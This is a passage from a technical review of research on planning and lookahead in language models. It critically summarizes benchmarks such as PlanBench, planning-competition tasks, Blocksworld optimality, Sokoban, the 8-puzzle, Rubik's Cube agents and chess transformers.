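In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) took this as evidence that language models do "approximate retrieval", piecing together likely answers from what they have read without working out which actions lead to the goal. He compared planning tests to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have shown how a candidate reasons but now mostly shows who has prepared. He argued that training a model on more planning problems would not answer the objection, because it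 only turns planning into retrieval. He recommended having a separate program check the model's plans and report their errors, as did *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024).

The drop after obfuscation is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. It is weaker evidence about whether language models in general can plan, because GPT-4 had to write its answer immediately and solved only a third of the plain puzzles. But a later test supports Kambhampati's position. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) told GPT-4 how to translate the strange names back into ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10% of the Mystery puzzles.

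### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery puzzles and 37.3% of those with random strings, while no ordinary model had reached 5% on either. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, with o1-preview solving 94% of the plain tasks and 52% of the obfuscated ones. The model could evidently do more than recall plans by their wording, but familiar wording still helped it a great deal.

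Success fell quickly as plans grew longer, starting at about 10 steps. On 110 plain puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. A constant error rate per step cannot explain this drop. If every puzzle in the original set had needed only two steps, the 97.8% success rate there would imply an error rate of about 1.1% per step and 64% success on a 40-step plan. Most of the original puzzles needed more than two steps, so a constant error rate would predict even higher success.

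The task must therefore have become harder as the plans grew, but the test cannot separate a limit on lookahead from two other possible causes. The longer puzzles had 6 to 20 blocks instead of 3 to 5, which made the position harder to track. The model's hidden reasoning also stopped growing at a certain length, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it.

A test with impossible goals gives more direct evidence about search. Valmeekam and colleagues added a contradictory condition to the goals of 100 small puzzles. The model called 27 of them impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a thorough search would have found that none met the goal. Apparently, the model either did not search that thoroughly or did not check its plans against the goal.

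The o1-preview model was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred puzzles, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 puzzles, in every version, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

Later models can overcome obfuscation with enough reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, does well on both plain and Mystery puzzles. A successful Mystery solution typically takes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than a plain one.

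Some models now come close to solving all of PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 problems from each of four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated with strange names, in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on every set, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3% and 49.3%. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6%, so GPT-5.4's low scores probably reflect how the researchers ran it more than what it can do. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote a formal description of each task and passed it to a classical planner, the combination solved between 90% and 100%, which shows that GPT-5.4 had understood most of the tasks, even the obfuscated ones.

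These scores are less exact than the earlier ones. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan, and when they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on the four sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5-mini may also reject valid plans that differ from the reference. This would lower scores, so it gives little reason to doubt that Gemini 3 Flash has nearly saturated these sets.

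### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. For the 2026 version, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

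Each model received the task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools. A validation program checked the plans and accepted any that worked, however long. The researchers also ran three classical planners, giving each 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The table compares the most successful planner, Scorpion Maidu, with the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

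| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Direct robots to paint a floor pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Direct planetary rovers to collect samples and send data | 31 | 16 | 15 |
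| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total of 360** | | **234** | **245** | **231** |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 tasks. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. Of the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

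Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks comes from Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns. Childsnack and Spanner both have simple routines that need no lookahead. In Spanner, picking up every spanner before going to the gate is enough. In Childsnack, a cook can make the allergy-safe sandwiches first, before the safe ingredients run out. A general-purpose planner isn't given these routines and has to search. The three planners also have different strengths, and using the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

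Miconic also has an easy routine, since the elevator can deliver passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. With up to 470 passengers, a long plan leaves many chances for mistakes, so those failures probably come from execution. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which solves any such puzzle without search. Sokoban requires more lookahead because a wrong push can be impossible to undo, and the planner did clearly better there.

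The longest valid plan, 1,729 steps by GPT-5, also came from Miconic. A model that errs at a constant rate can make no more than about one error in 2,500 steps if it is to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long. This takes very accurate state tracking but little lookahead, because the elevator can serve its passengers one at a time.

To obfuscate the tasks, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. This hurt some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer (152 instead of 205) and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer (93 instead of 157). DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld score fell from 19 tasks to 3. GPT-4.1 solved no obfuscated tasks.

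Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong results on the obfuscated tasks don't seem to depend mainly on recognizing the domains behind the random names. In its reasoning text, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. If recognition were the main reason for its results, obfuscation should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognize. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, a drop of 7% in the recognized domains and 5% in the others. It could still have used a routine that it worked out from the rules, because obfuscation doesn't hide structure.

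Small differences in these results may be due to chance, since each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. Its overall lead on the standard tasks is not much bigger than four tasks.

The planners need far less computing power than the language models. They use one processor core and typically finish within seconds on the tasks they solve, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. The researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. In any one domain, though, a specialized program can outperform general-purpose planners. Slaney and Thiébaux's Blocksworld program could already handle far larger puzzles in 1995. The comparison shows that language models have become versatile planners, but both they and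 general-purpose planners fail on tasks that a program with the right rule solves easily.

### Shortest plans and tokens per step

A model that solves a task with a simple routine may still produce a longer plan than necessary. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested how often Gemini 3 Pro finds a shortest plan. They generated Blocksworld tasks in which the goal is to stack a few chosen blocks into a tower and most blocks are irrelevant. They increased the height of the starting towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks, separately in some sets of tasks and together in others.

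In the three main sets, no starting tower contains more than one goal block. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(g − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and g is the number of goal blocks. Each covering block takes two steps to remove, one to unstack it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one task with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

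The formula also shows why these tasks need no search. A player who clears each goal block, leaves the other towers alone and builds the goal tower from the bottom up always produces a shortest plan. The tasks split into independent parts, and the only difficulty is finding the right blocks in a scrambled list and keeping track of them.

The fourth set, Interleaved Harvest, puts two goal blocks in each tower. When the player removes one goal block to reach the other, they can sometimes put the removed block straight onto the goal tower, which saves two steps. The player has to alternate between towers, so treating each tower separately no longer gives the shortest plan.

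| Set | What the researchers increased | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, up to about 1,000 blocks | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

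Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". This holds for most valid plans in the main sets, where 38 of 43 were as short as possible, but those 38 cover only 31% of the tasks. The model found a shortest plan for 21% of tasks in Harvest and 10% in the version with interleaved goals, where only 5 of the 18 valid plans were shortest. The paper also reports a success rate of about 58% for both versions of Harvest, but its detailed results show 33% and 36%.

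The overall percentages partly reflect how far the researchers extended each set, since most failures came on very large tasks. The comparison within valid plans avoids that problem, and it suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had a routine that happens to be optimal when a task's parts are independent, and kept using something like it when a better plan required coordinating them. Bohnet and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Even in the ordinary Harvest set, one valid plan took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

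The classical planners did badly in these tests, but they had only 60 seconds per task, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. LAMA, which accepts any valid plan, solved 7 of the 33 Grand Challenge tasks. A second planner, which guarantees a shortest plan, solved one task across all four sets. These results show that general search becomes slow as the number of blocks grows, but they don't show that the tasks are hard for a program that uses their structure. LAMA found shorter plans than Gemini 3 Pro on two of the interleaved tasks, with 84 steps instead of 110 and 106 instead of 132.

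Gemini 3 Pro's failures look more like execution errors than bad plans. In High Towers, at least ten of its invalid plans had exactly the right number of steps, and three more were two steps short, which is the number needed to move one block. Those plans seem to have been roughly right but wrong in a detail. Other plans failed completely, such as a 55-step answer to a task that needed 1,321 steps.

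The High Towers results also show that the model became less reliable per step as plans grew longer. It solved all eight tasks of up to 275 steps, five of the next eight (301 to 619 steps), and none of the remaining 32. At the error rate implied by those five successes in eight, it would have solved about six or seven of the 17 tasks of 665 to 1,347 steps that have published results, but it solved none of them.

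In successful attempts, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 thinking tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of plan length. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as the model simulating the solution one step at a time. In a published summary of its reasoning, the model traces which blocks sit on each goal block, lists them, and then removes them in order. A search that compared many alternatives would normally need far more tokens per step as plans grew, so the constant rate suggests that the model was following a procedure rather than searching. However, the rate was measured only on successful attempts, and the full reasoning text is hidden.

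Bohnet and colleagues suggest that failures begin when the model reaches its output limit. That is doubtful for many of the failures, because at 47 tokens per step, a 665-step plan needs only about 31,000 thinking tokens. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a limit of 65,536 tokens. If Gemini 3 Pro has the same limit, it has room for nearly 1,400 steps. Failed attempts did tend to use more tokens, so some may have reached the limit after the model had already gone wrong.

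To test whether Gemini 3 Pro depended on knowing about blocks, the researchers rewrote the tasks as changes to a star-shaped graph, with the table as the central node and each tower as an arm. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a node, and the rules never mention towers. Across the three main sets, the model produced 41 valid solutions in this form and 43 in the ordinary form, which is good evidence that it did not need the familiar wording.

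The model may still have recognized the puzzle. In one published example, the task uses the node names n2 and n49, but the printed answer uses b2 and b49, the block names from the original version. The detailed results list that task as a failure even though the answer had the right length. The different names could also be a mistake in preparing the paper. Either way, the same simple routine solves both versions, so solving the graph version doesn't show that the model searched.

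### Evidence for two separate planning abilities

Scores on whole plans reflect several skills at once. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these skills statistically, using 1,040 questions of eight types about planning tasks in 13 domains. Some ask which actions are legal now, what the state will be after an action, or whether a plan works. Others ask which facts or actions can never become possible, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan (called landmarks).

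The researchers used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, test-taker i answers question j correctly with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. This version assumes that a single planning ability explains all the results. Huang and colleagues compared it with versions that have two or more abilities. The one they preferred multiplies two probabilities:

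p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

In this version, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If a model's first ability exceeds what a question demands by 3 and its second falls short by 2, the two probabilities are 95% and 12%. Multiplying them gives about an 11% chance of a correct answer. If the abilities added up instead, the chance would be 73%.

The version that multiplies two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the version with a single ability. Adding the two abilities did no better than using one. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that planning questions make separate demands, all of which a model must meet.

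Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It matters most for judging which actions are legal, predicting their results and checking plans, so it is close to what this report calls state tracking. They call the second structural enumeration. It matters most for questions about landmarks and about what can ever become possible, which may require considering many futures, so it is closer to search, although none of the questions asks for a complete plan.

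The researchers tested models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Granite), with and without written reasoning. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. Most models also attempted the questions as agents that kept files of positions to explore, positions already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this method, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

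A further experiment tested whether the missing skill was enumeration. On questions about which facts could become true, Qwen3.5-27B was right 56.9% of the time with ordinary reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete list of what was reachable, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list. The model was evidently better at using the results of a search than at setting one up.

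Enumeration cannot be the only difficulty, though. On questions about which actions can never become possible, a complete list raised the same model's accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Scores that low also make the flat trend harder to interpret, because a real improvement might not show up on questions that nearly every model fails. Huang and colleagues note that models did much better on these questions when they could choose from given answers, but part of that gain comes from guessing. With written reasoning, models got 63% of the yes-or-no versions right, while random guessing would get about half.

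All the models had at most 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network), so the flat trend may not continue in larger ones. Corrêa and colleagues' results are some evidence that it does not. GPT-4.1 solved none of their 45 Sokoban tasks, while GPT-5 solved 15. The improvement is hard to attribute to structural enumeration alone, since better state tracking would also help, but Sokoban is one of the domains where simple routines are least likely to be enough.

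## Sokoban, sliding tiles and cube puzzles given to language models

Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and the Rubik's Cube cannot be solved by a routine as short as the one for Tower of Hanoi, so they should be better tests of search. Since late 2025, researchers have given all three to language models, and success rates have again fallen to zero or nearly zero on the harder puzzles. But many of the failures have little to do with looking ahead, because the models miscounted squares, made illegal moves or ran out of computing time.

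### One box in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, and each appeared in four orientations, making 80 levels. Models saw one solved example, could write up to 32,768 tokens, and tried each level eight times. Two of the models were DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss-120B. The methods section lists the third as GPT-5, but the results are for the smaller GPT-5-mini.

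All three models did best in short corridors, got worse quickly once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and eventually failed altogether. Monti and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle when they have to anticipate the goal more than 25 to 30 moves ahead.

A Sokoban corridor requires no lookahead. The player can only walk towards the goal or away from it, and no push can leave the box stuck in the wrong place. The solution is one letter, such as R for "right", repeated the correct number of times. In many versions of Sokoban, a blocked move does nothing, so a player could write R a hundred times and solve every corridor that runs to the right. Monti and colleagues accepted only the shortest solution, letter for letter, so that answer would have failed. Their test was hard because it required counting the squares and writing exactly that many letters.

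The researchers also suspect that the models miscount, with a small, constant chance of error at each square. But a constant error rate would make accuracy fall fastest at the start, and the models' accuracy held up in short corridors before it dropped. An error rate that rises with length would fit better. Neither kind of error rate explains why GPT-5-mini improved again at around 50 squares, which the researchers tentatively attribute to memorization.

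In the planning-competition tasks, the full GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator, which shows that 25 moves is not a general limit on plan length. The task description listed every passenger and floor by name, so the model didn't have to measure a drawing made of keyboard characters.

These models wrote more as the puzzles grew, whereas some of the models that attempted Tower of Hanoi wrote less. Each extra square added about 30 to 51 tokens to a correct answer, depending on the model, and about 55 to 86 to a wrong one, although token counts varied a lot between attempts at the same length. In long corridors, models often repeated the same step or piece of reasoning until they reached the token limit.

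An experiment with an external planner gives the best evidence that counting was the problem. GPT-5-mini described the level in PDDL, and a classical planner then solved it. (Other models tested could not use the tools reliably.) Accuracy still fell, though more slowly than before. Only seven errors in 320 attempts came from faulty syntax. In many of the other failures, the model described a corridor that was too short, so the planner solved a different puzzle from the one given. The model did worst on vertical corridors, where it has to count lines of text. Because the planner did all the search, a limit on lookahead cannot explain these failures.

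### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid with one empty space. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Each position allows two to four moves. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 of these arrangements, ten from each of five groups sorted by the length of the shortest solution. The models could not run code, and any valid solution counted. One prompt gave only the rules, another added three examples with step-by-step reasoning, and a third showed the same examples solved by a simple search that scores each move by how far the tiles are from their places.

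Models that failed got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal position they had reached. Some retries came with no feedback, while others came with feedback that identified the mistake. The most helpful feedback also included the length of the shortest solution from that position. In a separate test, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to choose one.

| Model | Best result, first attempt | Best result after retries | Choosing from a list of legal moves |
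|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking did best with the search examples, reaching 68% when given the most helpful feedback. Those solutions averaged about 75,000 tokens, 24 minutes and 49 moves, though 21 moves would have been enough. GPT-5-mini and Gemini reached 18% without any feedback comments, so they probably gained mostly from the extra attempts and saved progress. With the step-by-step examples, more detailed feedback lowered the success rates of both GPT-5 models.

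Success on first attempts did not fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer. For example, GPT-5-Thinking did as well on two groups of medium-length puzzles as on an easier group. Schepanowski and Ling take this as a sign that the models' problems with planning and state tracking matter more than the difficulty of the puzzle. With only ten puzzles in each group, the pattern could also be due to chance.

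Illegal moves were the main reason Gemini and Llama failed. In each of three printed attempts at one puzzle, Gemini slides the 2 tile diagonally into the empty space, although the prompt forbids diagonal moves. It then continues planning from a position it could not have reached, so looking further ahead would not have helped.

Schepanowski and Ling designed the test with a list of legal moves to remove this problem and isolate planning. The program updated the board after each choice, stopped the run if a position recurred, and allowed at most 50 moves. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided repeats, but on average it made almost 47 legal moves and reduced the tiles' total distance from their correct places by only about six squares.

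The researchers conclude that the models have a planning deficit even when they don't need to work out which moves are legal. But GPT-5-Thinking went from solving 30% of the puzzles to solving none, which shouldn't have happened if the test had only made the task easier. The format probably made planning harder. Each move was a new request that showed the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model that had worked out a full solution had to find it again on the next turn. It also couldn't see which earlier positions would end the run if it returned to them.

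The models were also prompted to give the move that "makes the most progress toward the goal", which encourages greedy play. Greedy play works badly in this puzzle because each slide takes one tile one square closer to its place or one square further away, so many moves tie. Also, if two tiles are in the right row but the wrong order, one has to leave the row to let the other past, which looks like a step backwards. The result shows that these models did not find a reliable route to the goal afresh on every turn. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can plan when they can keep a plan between turns.

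### Rubik's Cube and the jump in move counts

*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Rubik's Cube scrambles of known depth, the fewest moves that solve them. It used five scrambles at each of eight depths (1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20). In the main version, the agent received the colours of all 54 stickers as text. It could turn the cube by calling a function, and it could write and run Python programs that called the function thousands of times. Each run lasted at most 20 rounds of writing code and reading the output, or 30 minutes.

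GPT-5 solved 75% of the scrambles with depths from 1 to 4. The next best language models, Grok-4 and GPT-oss-120B, each solved 20%. When GPT-5 had to read the cube from pictures, its success rate fell to between 5% and 40%, depending on the view. No model solved any scrambles at depth 8 or beyond. When Gao and colleagues ran the best models three times per scramble, GPT-5's success rate fell only gradually up to depth 4, while Grok-4 could manage depth 1 but did much worse at depth 2. They tested nothing between depths 4 and 8, so they can't tell how abruptly GPT-5's success rate fell to zero.

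On the shallow scrambles, GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 turns per run, and Grok-4 averaged fewer than four. Gao and colleagues read a low count as a sign of intuition or simple heuristics, and a high count as a sign of explicit search. They describe the change from low to high counts as a jump, because an agent usually tries a few ideas that take little computation and starts a large search if they fail.

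The agents' programs support part of this reading. In one run, GPT-oss-120B wrote a program that tried sequences of turns on the cube itself and undid those that failed, which is clearly search. A single loop in a program can also make thousands of turns, which explains the jump. But the number of turns is a poor measure of search. One of GPT-5's printed programs used at least 936 turns, with no search, to work out how each face turn moves the stickers by scrambling and unscrambling the cube. It then searched more than a thousand positions in memory without turning the cube. An agent that did the same kind of search in its written reasoning would also have a low count, so Grok-4's four turns do not show that it relied on intuition.

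Gao and colleagues attribute the failure on deep scrambles to poor state tracking over long sequences. That explanation is doubtful for agents that write search programs, because the program tracks the position. A limited search budget is a simpler explanation. In GPT-5's program, the number of new positions rose about ninefold per turn, from 12 after one turn to 114 after two and 1,068 after three. At that rate, depth four has about 10,000 new positions and depth eight has nearly 80 million. GPT-5 averaged about 438,000 turns on the deep scrambles. If every turn had reached a new position, the search would have covered everything up to depth five and part of depth six.

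The collapse reflects the agents' choice of algorithm as well as the puzzle's depth. A program that searched forwards from the scramble and backwards from the solved cube could have solved a depth-8 scramble by covering only four moves from each end, or tens of thousands of positions. One agent tried searching from both ends, but Gao and colleagues report that it could not discard enough branches to finish.

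Faulty state tracking spoiled some runs. After its searches failed, GPT-oss-120B switched to a common beginner's method, which solves the cube in stages and needs very little search. Its program used a wrong map of the stickers, and the cube ended up no closer to being solved. Gao and colleagues give the depth of the cube in the printed GPT-5 run as 8, but GPT-5 solves it in 4 turns, so the stated depth is probably a mistake.

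With a ready-made solving program, GPT-5 solved 95% of the deep scrambles. When the program accepted the cube's description without reformatting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved all of them. The agents could evidently carry out a long solution once they had one.

### Committing to several moves at once

The number of moves a player can safely make before looking at the board again can also show something about its planning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACE* on Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to read pictures of the board and choose moves without writing out any reasoning. At each decision, the model proposed eight moves. In some tests, it played a fixed number of them, from one to eight, before seeing the board again. In others, it chose whether to play one, two, four or eight.

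The model had at most 15 decisions per sliding puzzle and 6 per Sokoban level, so committing to fewer moves also meant making fewer moves overall:

| Moves per decision | Most moves in a sliding puzzle | Most moves in a Sokoban level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 60 | 24 |
| 8 | 120 | 48 |

A player that looked at the board after every move could not solve any Sokoban level that needed more than six moves, however well it planned. The shortest solution to the example level in Li and colleagues' paper takes ten moves. In Sokoban, the best fixed number of moves between looks at the board was eight, with 32.8% of levels solved, but that may only be because the model needed enough moves to finish. In the sliding puzzles, the best number was three, with 45.3% solved, and neither number measures how far ahead the model planned.

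Letting the model choose how many moves to play raised its success rate to 60.9% in the sliding puzzles and 35.9% in Sokoban. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 64 puzzles, so the gain in Sokoban would be two levels. The comparison also favours free choice, because the model had just finished a round of training in which it chose for itself. Before that round, it solved up to 48.4% of the sliding puzzles and 34.4% of the Sokoban levels when playing a fixed number of moves. With free choice after that round, it solved eight more sliding puzzles and one more Sokoban level.

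The model's accuracy within each batch of moves is better evidence about planning. Li and colleagues found that longer batches stayed entirely on a shortest path to the goal less often than a constant error rate per move would predict. A mixture of easy and hard positions would have had the opposite effect, so the model probably did get worse as it moved further from the last board it had seen. In the printed Sokoban example, it pushes left three times instead of twice, and the third push drives a box into a corner, which makes the level unsolvable. In a sliding puzzle, the same miscount would only have wasted moves.

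Li and colleagues also tested larger models without any special training. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in any of the tests described here, solved 57.8% of the Sokoban levels when it chose how many moves to commit to, and 43.8% with the best of four fixed numbers of moves. The original Qwen model solved none. The tight limit on decisions makes it hard to tell how many of GPT-5.6-Terra's failures came from poor planning. Even without such a limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of the Sokoban levels in the planning-competition tasks. Much smaller networks trained only to play Sokoban can do well at it, and researchers have looked for plans inside them.

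### What changes when models can write code

Gao and colleagues also tested the agents without letting them write programs. Each agent had to list its next turns of the cube directly, though it could see the result and try again. On the shallow scrambles, GPT-5's success fell from 75% to 25%, so most of its success in the main test had depended on code. GPT-oss-120B fell from 20% to zero. Grok-4, which had hardly used programs to turn the cube, rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only two scrambles.

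A test that allows code measures whether a model can describe the puzzle correctly, choose a suitable algorithm and write a working program. The program then does the search, and how far ahead it gets depends on the puzzle's branching factor, the quality of the algorithm and the computing time. A faster computer can therefore increase the depth at which success collapses, even with the same model. For the 8-puzzle, an ordinary search program can go through all 181,440 positions in seconds, so success would probably stay near 100% at every depth. Schepanowski and Ling banned code from their test for this reason.

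Coding agents wrote Healey's record-setting Sokoban solver, which can solve levels that take hundreds of pushes. Language models without tools still fail many much smaller levels. The same model could produce both results, because it can design and test a good search program without ever working out a long line of pushes itself.

An agent that cannot run code may still search by making moves in the puzzle and observing the results, so banning code does not completely isolate lookahead. Without code, GPT-5 made about 73 times as many turns as the shortest solutions to the cube scrambles required, which suggests a lot of trial and error. A test of unaided lookahead has to require the whole solution before the first move, as the first attempts at the 8-puzzle did. The version with code is usually more relevant for judging what an agent could achieve in practice, since most deployed agents can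 run programs.

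## Chess puzzles that need more moves of lookahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to play chess without searching through later positions. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster's rating in online chess. The training data came from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. The chess engine Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, and the network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it scores every legal move in the current position and picks the highest.

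Its rating was 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles of widely varying difficulty. The table compares it with Stockfish and with two programs that learned chess by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

| Program | Search | Puzzles fully solved | Rating in a tournament among the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
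| AlphaZero's value network | No | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela's value network | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, and the new network nearly matched AlphaZero with search. But search still removes about 90% of Leela's failures on puzzles and adds 440 rating points. On Lichess, the new network's rating was 2299 against programs, much lower than against people. That may be partly because people resign lost games, and because people and programs rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare. A chess master who reviewed the network's games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

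These results started a debate over whether such a network carries out something like search in its layers or judges positions well enough to do without it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm into the network. They rule out memorization because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. This excludes memorization of whole positions, but not of patterns that recur in new ones. A network can also reproduce an algorithm's results without following its steps. Ruoss and colleagues also write that solving the puzzles depends entirely on value estimates good enough to use greedily, which sounds more like good judgment than search.

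If a network searches layer by layer, more layers should help it solve puzzles. In an experiment with smaller networks and a fixed number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. The higher accuracy with eight layers than with two or four is consistent with the network having learned to search, but this is only weak evidence because most complicated calculations need several layers. Researchers have since found some lookahead inside Leela's network, so "without search" means that the program around a network doesn't search, though the network itself may.

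The network does not carry a plan from one move to the next. In training, every forced mate was labeled as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same label. In won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, so Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Better labels might have solved this problem, but it shows that a player can choose strong moves one at a time without following through on a plan.

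### Accuracy by engine depth and length of mate

Razlighi and colleagues measured more directly how accuracy changes with the depth of lookahead a puzzle requires. They trained two networks on three million Lichess puzzles and tested them on 10,000 puzzles from other games. The first is the image generator that marks one move on a picture of the board. The second generates a short video of up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies. Neither network receives the rules of chess.

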